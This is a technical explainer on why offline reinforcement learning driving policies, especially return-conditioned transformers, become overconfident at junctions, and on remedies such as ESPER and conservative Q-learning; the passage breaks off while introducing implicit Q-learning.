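# Overconfidence in driving policies trained by offline reinforcement learning

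## How a driving policy is learned from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it practice during training. In automated driving, the recordings are logs of past drives, and the program learns a policy, which is a rule for setting a vehicle's steering, braking and acceleration. Some of these policies control the vehicle as if other road users will always act in its favor.

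*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) explains why driving is hard for a learning system with an example much like this one. A car at a junction is about to turn across the oncoming lane, and the driver of an approaching car may or may not slow down to leave room. The same steering and pedal movements can end in a clear turn or a crash, depending on other people's intentions, which the turning car cannot observe.

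### States, actions, rewards and returns

The turning car is the ego vehicle, the one that the software under test controls. Its *state* is the situation at one moment. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the state includes the vehicle's motion, its observations of the surroundings and its route. An *action* is what the vehicle does next. Depending on the system, it may be a decision such as "yield", a planned path several seconds long, or a single steering angle and acceleration. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the vehicle observes into an action.

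*Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. If the ego vehicle pulls out, the oncoming car might be slowing a second later or still approaching at full speed, and each outcome has a probability. The policy chooses the action but has only limited influence on which state follows. The oncoming driver's intention is also part of the state, but the sensors can't detect it. There is a separate formalism for such cases, the partially observable Markov decision process, but Villaflor and colleagues, like many others in the field, use the simpler version.

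A *reward* is a number that scores each step. *DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an offline system for a driving simulator, uses a typical reward. At every step, the vehicle gains points equal to its speed as long as it stays at or below a desired speed, and it loses points for drifting from the lane centre or cornering sharply. It also loses 1 point for standing still with more than 10 metres of free road ahead, and 100 points for a collision.

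The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the drive, $R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$. Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways the drive could go, weighted by their probability.

This example applies the reward from *DiDrive* to the junction, using invented numbers. The drive lasts ten steps at 5 metres per second, with no lane or cornering penalties, and a crash ends it. Pulling out at once earns 10 × 5 = 50 if the oncoming driver yields. If the driver does not yield and the cars collide at the fourth step, the return is 4 × 5 − 100 = −80. Waiting two steps and then turning earns 8 × 5 − 2 = 38. If the driver yields with probability $p$, the expected return from pulling out is $50p - 80(1-p)$, which exceeds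 38 only when $p$ is above about 0.91. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 moves that threshold to about 0.99. The right action therefore depends on a probability that the policy has to estimate correctly and a penalty that an engineer chose.

### Copying, practising, and learning from the log

The simplest way to learn a policy from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy the recorded driver's actions. The model receives an observation and outputs an action or a path, and training reduces the difference between that output and what the driver did. A cloned policy pulls out where recorded drivers pulled out in similar-looking situations. Because training uses no reward, it doesn't mark a crash as worse than a slow turn.

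Cloning also has trouble once the vehicle drives itself. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a small error in lane centring that grows until the vehicle leaves the road, because the training data contain few examples of recovery from such errors. They add that two paths can be equally close to the expert's path while one is smooth and the other full of hard braking. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) point out in *Beyond Policy Support* that a cloned policy also inherits the expert's faults.

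In online reinforcement learning, the policy drives and collects rewards, and training adjusts it to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. This can produce better driving than the demonstrations, but *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes millions of interactions in many cases. Early training also includes collisions, so developers cannot do it on public roads. They can use a simulator instead, but the policy then learns how simulated traffic behaves, which may differ from how real drivers behave.

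Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on previously collected experience and gathers no more during training (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Unlike cloning, it uses the reward, so it can in principle favour the better decisions in the log and combine them into a policy that drives better than the recorded drivers. It also avoids the crashes that a policy would have while learning online. The method appeals to developers because large driving datasets already exist.

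During training, the policy cannot try an action and observe the result. If the log contains no case of a car pulling out in front of traffic two seconds away, training must still estimate the value of that action so the policy can compare it with others. Estimates made without data tend to be too high.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and what overconfidence means

At the junction, a policy can be uncertain for two reasons. One is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data would not remove. *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a car that has driven straight so far and may now turn or carry on. A million more recordings would give a sharper estimate of how often drivers in that position turn, but they would not show what this driver is about to do.

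*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data about a situation or an action. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual layout that never appeared in training. More recordings help if they cover the situation or action that lacked data.

Epistemic uncertainty and uncertainty about what other drivers will do call for different remedies. A developer can address the first by collecting more data or by keeping the policy to familiar actions. Neither measure helps the policy predict what an oncoming driver will do. Pulling out at a junction may be among the most familiar actions in the log and still be risky. The policy can reduce that risk by choosing actions that leave room for the bad outcome, such as creeping forward only far enough to see.

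For the purposes of driving safety, a policy is *overconfident* if it acts as though a favourable traffic outcome were assured when it is not. The definition depends on how the policy behaves, not on the confidence it reports, and many driving policies report none. A policy can therefore be overconfident even if its predictor is well calibrated. For example, the predictor might correctly put the chance that an oncoming car yields at 60 per cent, and the vehicle might pull out anyway.

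The outcome of a single turn does not show whether a policy is overconfident. With the invented numbers above, a policy that pulls out when 95 per cent of drivers would yield maximises its expected return, even though it crashes one time in twenty. A reward that makes this the best choice may be objectionable, but the problem is then the penalty rather than overconfidence. Evidence of overconfidence has to come from a pattern in which the policy pulls out just as readily when the other driver is unlikely to yield, or leaves itself no space to stop if the other driver keeps coming.

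### Two sequence models from 2021

Much of the research on overconfident driving policies starts from two 2021 methods, the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer. Both treat a drive as a sequence and continue it with a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use to continue text.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, first rewrite the recordings. At every time step they compute the return that the recorded drive went on to collect from there, and place it before the state and the action, which gives a sequence of the form

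$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots$$

The model then learns to predict each recorded action from what precedes it, including the return that was still to come. In effect it learns which actions usually went with which results. Choosing an action on the road takes four steps, which repeat until the drive ends:

1. An engineer sets a target return before the drive, say 50.
2. The model receives the target together with the recent history of states, actions and earlier targets.
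3. It outputs the action that best fits a drive with that history and that return, and the vehicle carries the action out.
4. The software observes the new state, subtracts the reward just earned from the target (50 becomes 45 after a reward of 5), and goes back to step 2.

This method is called return conditioning. The network predicts what a driver who was about to collect 50 points would have done, without ever computing how good an action is.

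Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea's promise with the task of finding the shortest path through a network of points. They trained the model only on random walks, with a penalty of 1 for each step before the walk reached the goal. When they then conditioned the model on high returns, it produced optimal paths. In that network, though, a given move always leads to the same point.

The target return strongly affects the model's behaviour. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that it is usually set above the highest theoretically possible return, to push the model towards its best behaviour. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) uses a Decision Transformer to switch traffic lights for ambulances and fire engines. Raising the target makes the model clear the road more aggressively for the emergency vehicle, with more disruption to other traffic.

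The Trajectory Transformer plans ahead explicitly. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) convert every number in the recording into discrete tokens and train the model to predict the states and rewards as well as the actions. The model can therefore generate an imagined continuation of the drive, including the movements of the oncoming car, whereas the Decision Transformer predicts only the ego vehicle's next action.

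Janner and colleagues choose among continuations using beam search, a procedure from language processing. The search extends each of a few partial sequences by one step in several ways, scores the results, keeps the best few, and repeats. In language processing, the score is the probability of the text. For driving, the search draws likely steps from the model but ranks the sequences by predicted reward so far plus the predicted return from there on. When the search reaches its planning horizon, the vehicle executes the first action of the top sequence, and the search restarts from the new state.

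At the junction, the search might include three imagined futures. In one, the ego vehicle pulls out and the other car slows (50 points); in another, it pulls out and they collide (−80); and in the third, it waits (38). The first scores highest, so the vehicle pulls out.

Janner and colleagues saw a safety advantage in this design. The model generates actions the same way it generates everything else, so it tends to propose actions that resemble those in the log, and they did not need explicit conservatism, the practice of marking down actions that the data support poorly. The tendency to stay close to the log protects against epistemic uncertainty, but the oncoming driver is an example of the other kind. With that kind, both methods share a weakness that Villaflor and colleagues call optimism bias, a tendency to choose actions that succeed only if the environment happens to respond favorably.

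### Offline planners in 2025 and 2026

Return conditioning is still in use, as the two 2026 papers on it show, but recent offline planners for cars tend to use one network to generate candidate paths and another, the *critic*, to estimate the return of each. The generator is often a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible path. Such a model can keep "go" and "yield" as separate options, where a simpler network might average them into one hesitant path.

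*RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) compresses a 2025 diffusion planner so that it needs only two refinement steps. The compressed model produces several candidate paths, and a critic trained on recorded and generated paths picks the one to drive. This takes about 18 milliseconds, compared with 101 for the original planner. Selim and colleagues use critics during training instead. They first train a path generator to imitate the recorded drivers, then push it towards paths that score highly with a group of critics. Each path's score is the critics' average estimate minus a multiple of their disagreement. An imitation term keeps the policy close to the recorded driving, and a further penalty applies to paths that fit badly with how the surrounding traffic moved in the recording.

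This kind of critic estimates an *expected* return. Given enough recorded turns, crashes and time-consuming near misses both lower its estimate, so nothing in its design makes it value pulling out by the best result alone. This is an improvement on conditioning on a high target. But the critic still depends on the log containing enough bad outcomes, and few recorded drives end in a crash.

Purely offline training is also only part of current practice. According to Yang and colleagues, driving models are usually trained by imitation first and then refined, and most refinement by reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimisation. This method samples several paths for the same scene, scores them, and shifts the policy towards those that score above the group's average. The scores may come from fixed rules, a simulator or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how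 a scene will develop after a given action.

### Four terms for testing

An *open-loop test* compares the policy's output with a recording, so the policy's actions do not affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy drives, and its actions affect what it observes next. *Log replay* is a form of simulation in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does; *DriveMLP* (2026) also uses it to train a policy. *Reactive traffic* consists of simulated road users that respond to the ego vehicle, often by a simple car-following rule. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) criticise such rules as too rigid to resemble human driving.

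Log replay can be used in a closed-loop test in which the ego vehicle moves freely while other road users follow their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025) does this to keep the other cars' movements realistic, and lists their failure to react to the ego vehicle as the limitation.

The choice between log replay and reactive traffic can change a test's result. On a set of difficult scenarios under log replay, Selim and colleagues scored a cloned policy at 78.4 out of 100 and their own offline planner at 78.3. With reactive traffic, the cloned policy scored 68.2 and the planner 72.9. The effect is stronger for the car at the junction. If the oncoming driver yielded in the recording, the replayed car slows down every time, so a policy that would have pulled out whether or not the other car yielded passes the test.

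## Why conditioning on good outcomes mistakes luck for skill

A drive can earn a high return because the driver chose well or because other people happened to cooperate, and the log records the same return either way. The Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer both pick actions associated with high returns, so they also pick actions that did well by chance. Villaflor and colleagues demonstrate this error on a problem small enough to solve by hand.

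### Five states and two actions

Every episode starts in the same state and ends after one action. Action 1 leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth −10, with equal probability. Action 2 leads to a state worth 6 or a state worth 4, with equal probability. The expected return is 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and action 2 also has the better worst case. The training data come from a policy that chooses between the two actions at random.

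With enough data, the Trajectory Transformer can predict all four outcomes with the right probabilities and still choose action 1. Its search keeps the sequence with the highest return, which is action 1 followed by an outcome of 10. But the policy controls only the action, and action 1 leads to −10 half the time.

Searching more continuations doesn't help, because it raises the chance of finding a lucky one. Suppose an action leads to the best possible return one time in 20. A search that draws 20 independent continuations of that action has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that reaches that return, and with 100 continuations the chance is 99 per cent. Villaflor and colleagues point to a similar failure in chess, where Ozair and colleagues (2021) tested versions of the game-playing program MuZero. The version that planned as if the opponent were an unknown part of the environment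 played far worse than the one that planned for an adversary.

The Decision Transformer also chooses action 1, but for a different reason. Practitioners commonly set its target return to the highest return in the data, which is 10 here. Only action 1 ever preceded a return of 10, so the model outputs action 1 with certainty. Any return-conditioned method would do the same, whatever network it used.

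Lowering the target to 6 fixes this example, because the model then takes action 2. But the engineer has to know that 6 is the right number. The expected return of the better action is 5, and no episode in the data has that return. On the road, the attainable return also changes from one junction to the next, depending on what other drivers do. Villaflor and colleagues write that a target that is not always feasible can make the vehicle overly aggressive, while a lower one can keep it from taking advantage of situations that turn out well.

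### Bayes' rule at the junction

The five-state problem is extreme because only one action can produce the target. For the general case, *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the policy that return conditioning converges to, given unlimited data and a network that can fit them exactly.

Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the fraction of recorded drivers in state $s$ who took action $a$. Let $P(g \mid s, a)$ be the chance that a drive went on to collect return $g$ after that action, and $P(g \mid s)$ the same chance across all recorded actions. The probability of seeing action $a$ and return $g$ together can then take two forms:

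$$P(a \mid s, g)\,P(g \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, a).$$

Dividing by $P(g \mid s)$ gives the conditioned policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

The policy multiplies how often the recorded drivers took each action by a ratio. The ratio is above 1 if the target return followed that action more often than it followed recorded actions on average. The formula does not include how badly the drives that missed the target return went.

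In an invented example with simpler numbers than the earlier ten-step drive, a vehicle can turn at once or wait for a gap. Turning at once usually works but sometimes ends in a crash. Waiting is safe, and occasionally a gap opens straight away, so the vehicle loses no time.

| Action | Better outcome | Worse outcome | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10, with probability 0.9 | −100, with probability 0.1 | −1 |
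| Wait | 10, with probability 0.2 | 5, with probability 0.8 | 6 |

Half the recorded drivers went and half waited. Conditioning on a return of 10 gives

$$\pi(\text{go} \mid 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

The policy goes 82 per cent of the time, although waiting scores 7 points more on average. Its expected return is about 0.3, compared with 2.5 for the recorded drivers, and it crashes in 8.2 per cent of turns, compared with their 5 per cent. Training on these drivers and asking for their best result has produced a worse driver than one picked at random from them. If the software always takes the most likely action instead of sampling, the vehicle goes every time and crashes in one turn out of ten.

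The size of the crash penalty doesn't affect how often the policy goes. If the penalty were −1,000,000 instead of −100, the policy would still go 82 per cent of the time, because the calculation uses only the probability of a return of 10. An engineer who conditions on the best return therefore can't change the policy's behaviour by adjusting the penalty, whereas they could if the policy maximised expected return.

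The policy's behaviour does depend on how often the recorded drivers went. If only one in ten of them had gone, the formula would give 33 per cent. Training on more cautious drivers therefore produces a more cautious policy, but in this case it would still go more than three times as often as they did.

Developers often set the target above the highest possible return. The formula is then undefined because $P(g \mid s)$ is zero, and the data contain no examples to copy. The network still outputs an action, which depends on how it extrapolates. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the training objective does not constrain behaviour in that range. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, excessively high or low targets generally hurt the Decision Transformer's performance.

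### Which goals a policy can reach reliably

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) ask which targets a conditioned policy can meet every time. They begin with a gambling task with three actions, one of which always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of these gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5.

If the recorded player picks all three actions equally often, the episodes that paid exactly 1 are two-thirds safe choices and one-third gambles. A policy that copies those episodes gambles a third of the time and earns $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$ on average, even though its target was 1 and the safe choice always pays 1.

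Their Theorem 2.1 gives the general condition. Let $I(\tau)$ be whatever number or label the method conditions on, such as the return of a drive $\tau$. A target value $z$ that occurs in the data is *consistently achievable* if the conditioned policy hits it every time. The theorem states that this holds if and only if, at every step,

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z).$$

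The condition requires that, once the earlier states and actions are known, learning that a drive met the target tells us nothing new about how the surroundings behaved. The turn violates this condition because the other driver yielded in 90 per cent of all drives in which the car went, but in every one of those that scored 10.

The theorem follows from the fact that the probability of a whole drive is a product of action probabilities, which the policy determines, and transition probabilities, which the environment determines. A conditioned policy copies its action probabilities from the drives that met the target. If the transitions in those drives were typical, the policy reproduces the same mix of drives, all of which meet the target. If the transitions were luckier than usual, the policy copies the actions but not the luck, so its own drives may miss the target.

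A policy can drive well and still miss its target. In the invented turn, conditioning on 5 makes the policy wait every time, which is the right choice. But the target still isn't consistently achievable, because one time in five a gap opens and the vehicle earns 10. Developers therefore can't rely on the target to predict performance.

More data cannot remove the error, because the calculation above already assumes unlimited data. A larger log would give a more precise estimate of the 90 per cent, but the selected drives would still contain only drivers who yielded. Paster and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. Increasing the training data from 5 per cent of the dataset to all 5 million frames did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

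The problem was easy to miss in 2021 because the standard tests had little randomness. Most offline benchmarks used simulated walking robots or Atari games, where repeating a sequence of actions gives nearly the same result, so a high return is good evidence that the actions were good.

### Averaging the luck away

Paster and colleagues also proposed a fix called ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), which replaces each drive's return with the average return of a group of drives with similar behavior.

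To form the groups, one network assigns each recorded trajectory to a cluster. A second network uses the cluster label to help predict the recorded actions, and a third uses it to help predict the next state. Training adjusts the labels so that they improve the action predictions but worsen the state predictions. A label that meant "the other driver yielded" would help to predict the next state, so training removes that information. Putting every drive into one cluster would also remove it, but then the label would not help to predict the actions.

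ESPER then computes the average return in each cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on those averages. At the junction, ideal clusters would be "went" and "waited". Every drive that went would be labeled −1, even if it ended well, and every drive that waited would be labeled 6, so a policy conditioned on 6 would wait.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions and lowers the estimates for those poorly supported by the data. Besides gambling and 2048, they used the board game Connect Four, against an opponent who played perfectly except for a 20 per cent chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. The player could win by sound play, or could stack pieces in that column and rely on the opponent failing to block. Half the training games came from a near-optimal player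 and half from one that always stacked the rightmost column. Connect Four is the closest of the three tasks to driving, because the gamble succeeds only if someone else acts in the player's favour.

The highest possible average score is 1 in each task. The figures are the best that each method reached, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
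|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain. The paper's results table lists 0.80, but its text gives the return-conditioned policy at most 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher in either case, but whether the Decision Transformer beat conservative Q-learning depends on which figure is correct.

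ESPER's targets were also better forecasts of what the policy achieved. That is useful for a vehicle, since a developer can't try several targets in traffic to see which is safe, though none of the three tasks involved a vehicle. But ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of how states change, its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and it can produce different clusters from the same log.

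*Dichotomy of Control*, a related 2022 method by Mengjiao Yang and three co-authors, also separates what the policy controls from what it does not, using hidden variables learned from the data. Yang's team also found a mistake in an earlier draft of ESPER, which assumed that the condition in its theorem needed to cover only the current state and action. Their counterexample showed that the condition must cover the whole history of the drive. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem and report that policies without memory still work well in practice.

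### A guarantee for nearly deterministic problems

Return conditioning does work when chance plays almost no part, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a number on "almost". They consider problems with $H$ decisions, each earning a reward between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 rests on three assumptions:

- *Return coverage.* From every starting state, a fraction of at least $\alpha$ of the recorded drives earned exactly the target return.
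- *Near determinism.* In every state and for every action, there is one usual reward and next state, and the chance of anything else is at most $\epsilon$.
- *Consistency.* The target falls by the reward just earned, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

Under these assumptions, the expected return of the policy falls short of the average target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

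The policy is optimal if $\epsilon$ is zero, the target equals the best achievable return, and some recorded drives reached that return. This holds even if the starting state varies at random.

With any substantial randomness, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall soon exceeds $H$. It is then uninformative, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the shortfall can never exceed $H$.

| Decisions $H$ | Coverage $\alpha$ | Chance $\epsilon$ | Bound | Largest possible shortfall |
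|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 120 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,200 | 100 |

At ten decisions per second, a hundred decisions cover ten seconds of driving. If a tenth of the drives reach the target, the bound is informative only if surprises happen less than once in 1,200 steps. $\epsilon$ also has to cover the worst state in the problem, so a single kind of junction where one driver in ten fails to yield raises it to at least 0.1 for the whole drive.

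Because an empty bound doesn't prove that a policy will fail, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built small counterexamples in which it does. In one, action 1 always gives a reward of $1-\epsilon$, while action 2 gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes action 2, giving up a certain 0.99 for an average of 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 instead makes it take action 1.

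Another example has no such solution. Every return is either 0 or 1. Action 1 succeeds with probability $1-\epsilon$, but the recorded policy takes it only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. Action 2 succeeds with probability $\epsilon$, and the recorded policy takes it the rest of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the good action works 95 per cent of the time and makes up 5 per cent of the log. Conditioning on 1 gives

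$$\pi(\text{action 1} \mid 1) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The data contain exactly as many lucky successes from the bad action as earned successes from the good one, so a policy conditioned on success chooses each action equally often. It succeeds half the time, when 95 per cent was possible. An engineer can't fix this by changing the target return, because the only other return in the data is 0, and conditioning on that makes the policy choose the bad action almost always.

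Conditioning on good outcomes can also fail in a deterministic problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one in which the good first action leads to a better outcome only if the later actions are also good. The recorded policy produces such drives so rarely that learning from them takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recordings, where $H$ is the number of decisions in a drive. With 20 decisions, that is ten billion recordings. Methods that estimate values step by step can avoid this because they need examples of the individual steps, not of a complete successful drive.

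### Success rates can rise while returns fall

A result in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. When every logged episode is labeled a success or a failure, a policy that exactly copies the mix of actions in the successful episodes never has a lower success rate than the recorded policy, even when outcomes depend on chance.

The invented turn fits the theorem if a return of 10 counts as success. The recorded drivers succeed 55 per cent of the time, and the conditioned policy 77 per cent. The expected return still falls from 2.5 to 0.3, because the success rate counts a crash and a five-point wait as the same failure. Russo warns that when success is defined as any return above a chosen threshold, as is common, the policy may improve faster but at something other than the true objective.

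In the counterexample where every return is 0 or 1, the two measures are equal, and conditioning raises the success rate from the recorded policy's 9.5 per cent to 50 per cent. This is still far below the best available rate.

Russo also derived a lower bound on the relative gain in success rate from a single round of conditioning. The bound is the square of the ratio between the standard deviation and the mean of the success probabilities across the recorded actions. In the turn, those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so the mean is 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.35, and the bound is about 0.40. The rise from 55 to 77 per cent is a relative gain of 40 per cent. If the probabilities are close together, conditioning changes almost nothing. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and conditioning raises the overall rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

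This suggests a safer label for driving, which defines success as the absence of a crash. The conditioned policy then goes 47 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the crash rate falls from 5 per cent to 4.7. The improvement is small because most drives in the log were successes whichever action the driver took.

Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild conditions on the problem, repeating the procedure converges to the best policy that uses only actions from the initial policy. In the example where one round raised the good action's share from 5 to 50 per cent, a second round raises it to 95 per cent and a third to 99.7 per cent.

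Their version also handles graded rewards. Each round rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies each action's probability by its expected return, and divides by the average over actions. This update accounts for the full penalty of a crash, but it is slow at the junction. If −100 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, going has an expected return of 0.90 and waiting 0.96. One round lowers the share of going from 50 per cent to 48, and it takes 68 rounds to bring it below 1 per cent.

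The repetition also creates a problem for a policy that learns from a fixed log, because each round requires the expected returns of the *updated* policy. A developer could get these by running that policy in a simulator or a test fleet. Without new driving, the developer has to estimate them from the old recordings, which brings back the value estimation that return conditioning had avoided.

### What the repairs leave open

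Some recent theory fixes a different weakness, which is that plain return conditioning cannot reliably *stitch*, or combine the good beginning of one recorded drive with the good ending of another. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulated maze. Some recordings run from the left-hand start to the goal, while others run upwards from the bottom start and never reach it. A policy that starts at the bottom succeeds only if it joins the beginning of the second kind of recording to the end of the first.

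Reinforced RCSL replaces the running target at every step with the highest return in the log from the current state onwards. In deterministic problems, the resulting policy provably does at least as well as ordinary conditioning, and a multi-step version provably finds the best policy the data support. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, a version of the method scored 602 points in total, against 524 for the best fixed target with the same kind of policy.

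At the junction, however, the highest recorded return is 10, so the repaired method still goes 82 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues also give a guarantee for problems with chance, but it shows only that training recovers the policy they define, which can be arbitrarily bad. They call the failure under chance a fundamental limitation of this family of methods and leave finding a theoretical solution within the family as an open problem. ESPER and *Dichotomy of Control* can get further because they change what the policy conditions on.

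Chance in the environment doesn't always hurt return-conditioned methods this much. Rawat simulated a shop that sells 30 perishable items over 20 periods while demand varies at random. The Decision Transformer earned 96.3 per cent of the optimal income, a simpler return-conditioned network 97.0, copying the recorded prices 96.8, and conservative Q-learning 92.6. The recorded prices were already close to optimal, and the target return was close to what an optimal policy would earn. When Rawat made the recorded prices nearly random, both return-conditioned methods fell to about 86 per cent, while copying stayed above 95.

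The shop is a milder test than a junction because its income adds up over many sales, so good and bad luck partly cancel and no single sale can ruin the episode. On a drive, a crash can outweigh everything else that happened. The theory gives most reason to worry when a common action usually turns out well but occasionally ends in disaster, and the policy has a target that only the good outcomes reach.

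The invented turn is also harsher than real driving in one respect, because it allows only one decision. A real policy observes the road many times a second and may still be able to brake if the oncoming car doesn't slow. How much this helps depends on whether the log includes drivers who broke off a turn, and on what the model does once it can no longer reach its target.

These results apply to return conditioning and to searches that rank imagined futures by their best result, not to offline reinforcement learning as a whole. A critic that averages over the same recorded turns estimates −1 for going and 6 for waiting, so a policy that follows it waits. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods don't need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target return, although in practice they are often unstable and hard to debug. But if the log contained none of the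 crashes, the critic would estimate 10 for going, and its policy would go too.

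## Why gaps in the data inflate expected results

A critic that averages over recorded turns also has to estimate the value of actions that recorded drivers rarely or never took. Those estimates contain errors, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value is overestimated.

### The highest of ten noisy estimates

For each state $s$ and action $a$, value-based methods learn a *Q-value*, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from then on. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

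Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the estimate of each action's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5, and the highest of 100 would average about 2.5. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore inflates the policy's predicted result, even though every action is worth the same.

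The errors in estimates made from a driving log also differ in size. Suppose nine of ten equally good actions are common, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and one is rare, with an error of standard deviation 3. The rare action then has the highest estimate 48 per cent of the time, and when it does, its estimate is about 2.5 too high on average. If the rare action is underestimated, the policy does not choose it, so the error does no harm.

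Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that online training corrects overestimates because the policy tries the overrated action and observes its actual value. In a simulator, a policy that overrates pulling out one second ahead of a truck soon crashes, and the next update lowers the estimate. In offline training, the policy never tries the action and the log stays the same, so further training on it leaves the error in place.

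### How one error spreads

Q-learning builds its estimates one step at a time. For each recorded step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The next state comes from the log, but the maximum covers every possible action there, including those that no recorded driver took. An inflated estimate at $s'$ therefore raises the estimate for the state before it, and then for the one before that.

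If the ten worthless actions are available in every state, with new, independent errors each time, and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimated value grows from 1.5 with one step to about 15 with ten steps and 98 with a hundred, while the true value stays at 0. A hundred steps is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second. Real errors are not independent, so the actual growth can be slower or faster.

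### Three ways to restrain the estimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the training objective. Kumar and colleagues minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the log, $\pi$ is the policy and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. The part in brackets lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions in the log. If a table could store every value exactly, a single update would give

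$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is again the fraction of recorded drivers who took the action. Suppose 5 per cent of drivers pulled out, and the policy would do so half the time. The update lowers the value of pulling out by $9\alpha$ and raises the value of waiting by about $0.5\alpha$.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is very likely not to exceed its true expected return. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single common action can still be too high. For simplicity, they also assume that every action occurs in every recorded state, which isn't true of a driving log.

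Many implementations replace the first expectation with $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty applies mainly to the actions with the highest estimates. Guillen-Perez (2025) uses this form in *From Imitation to Optimization* to train a policy on logs of real driving.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, divide the work into three steps:

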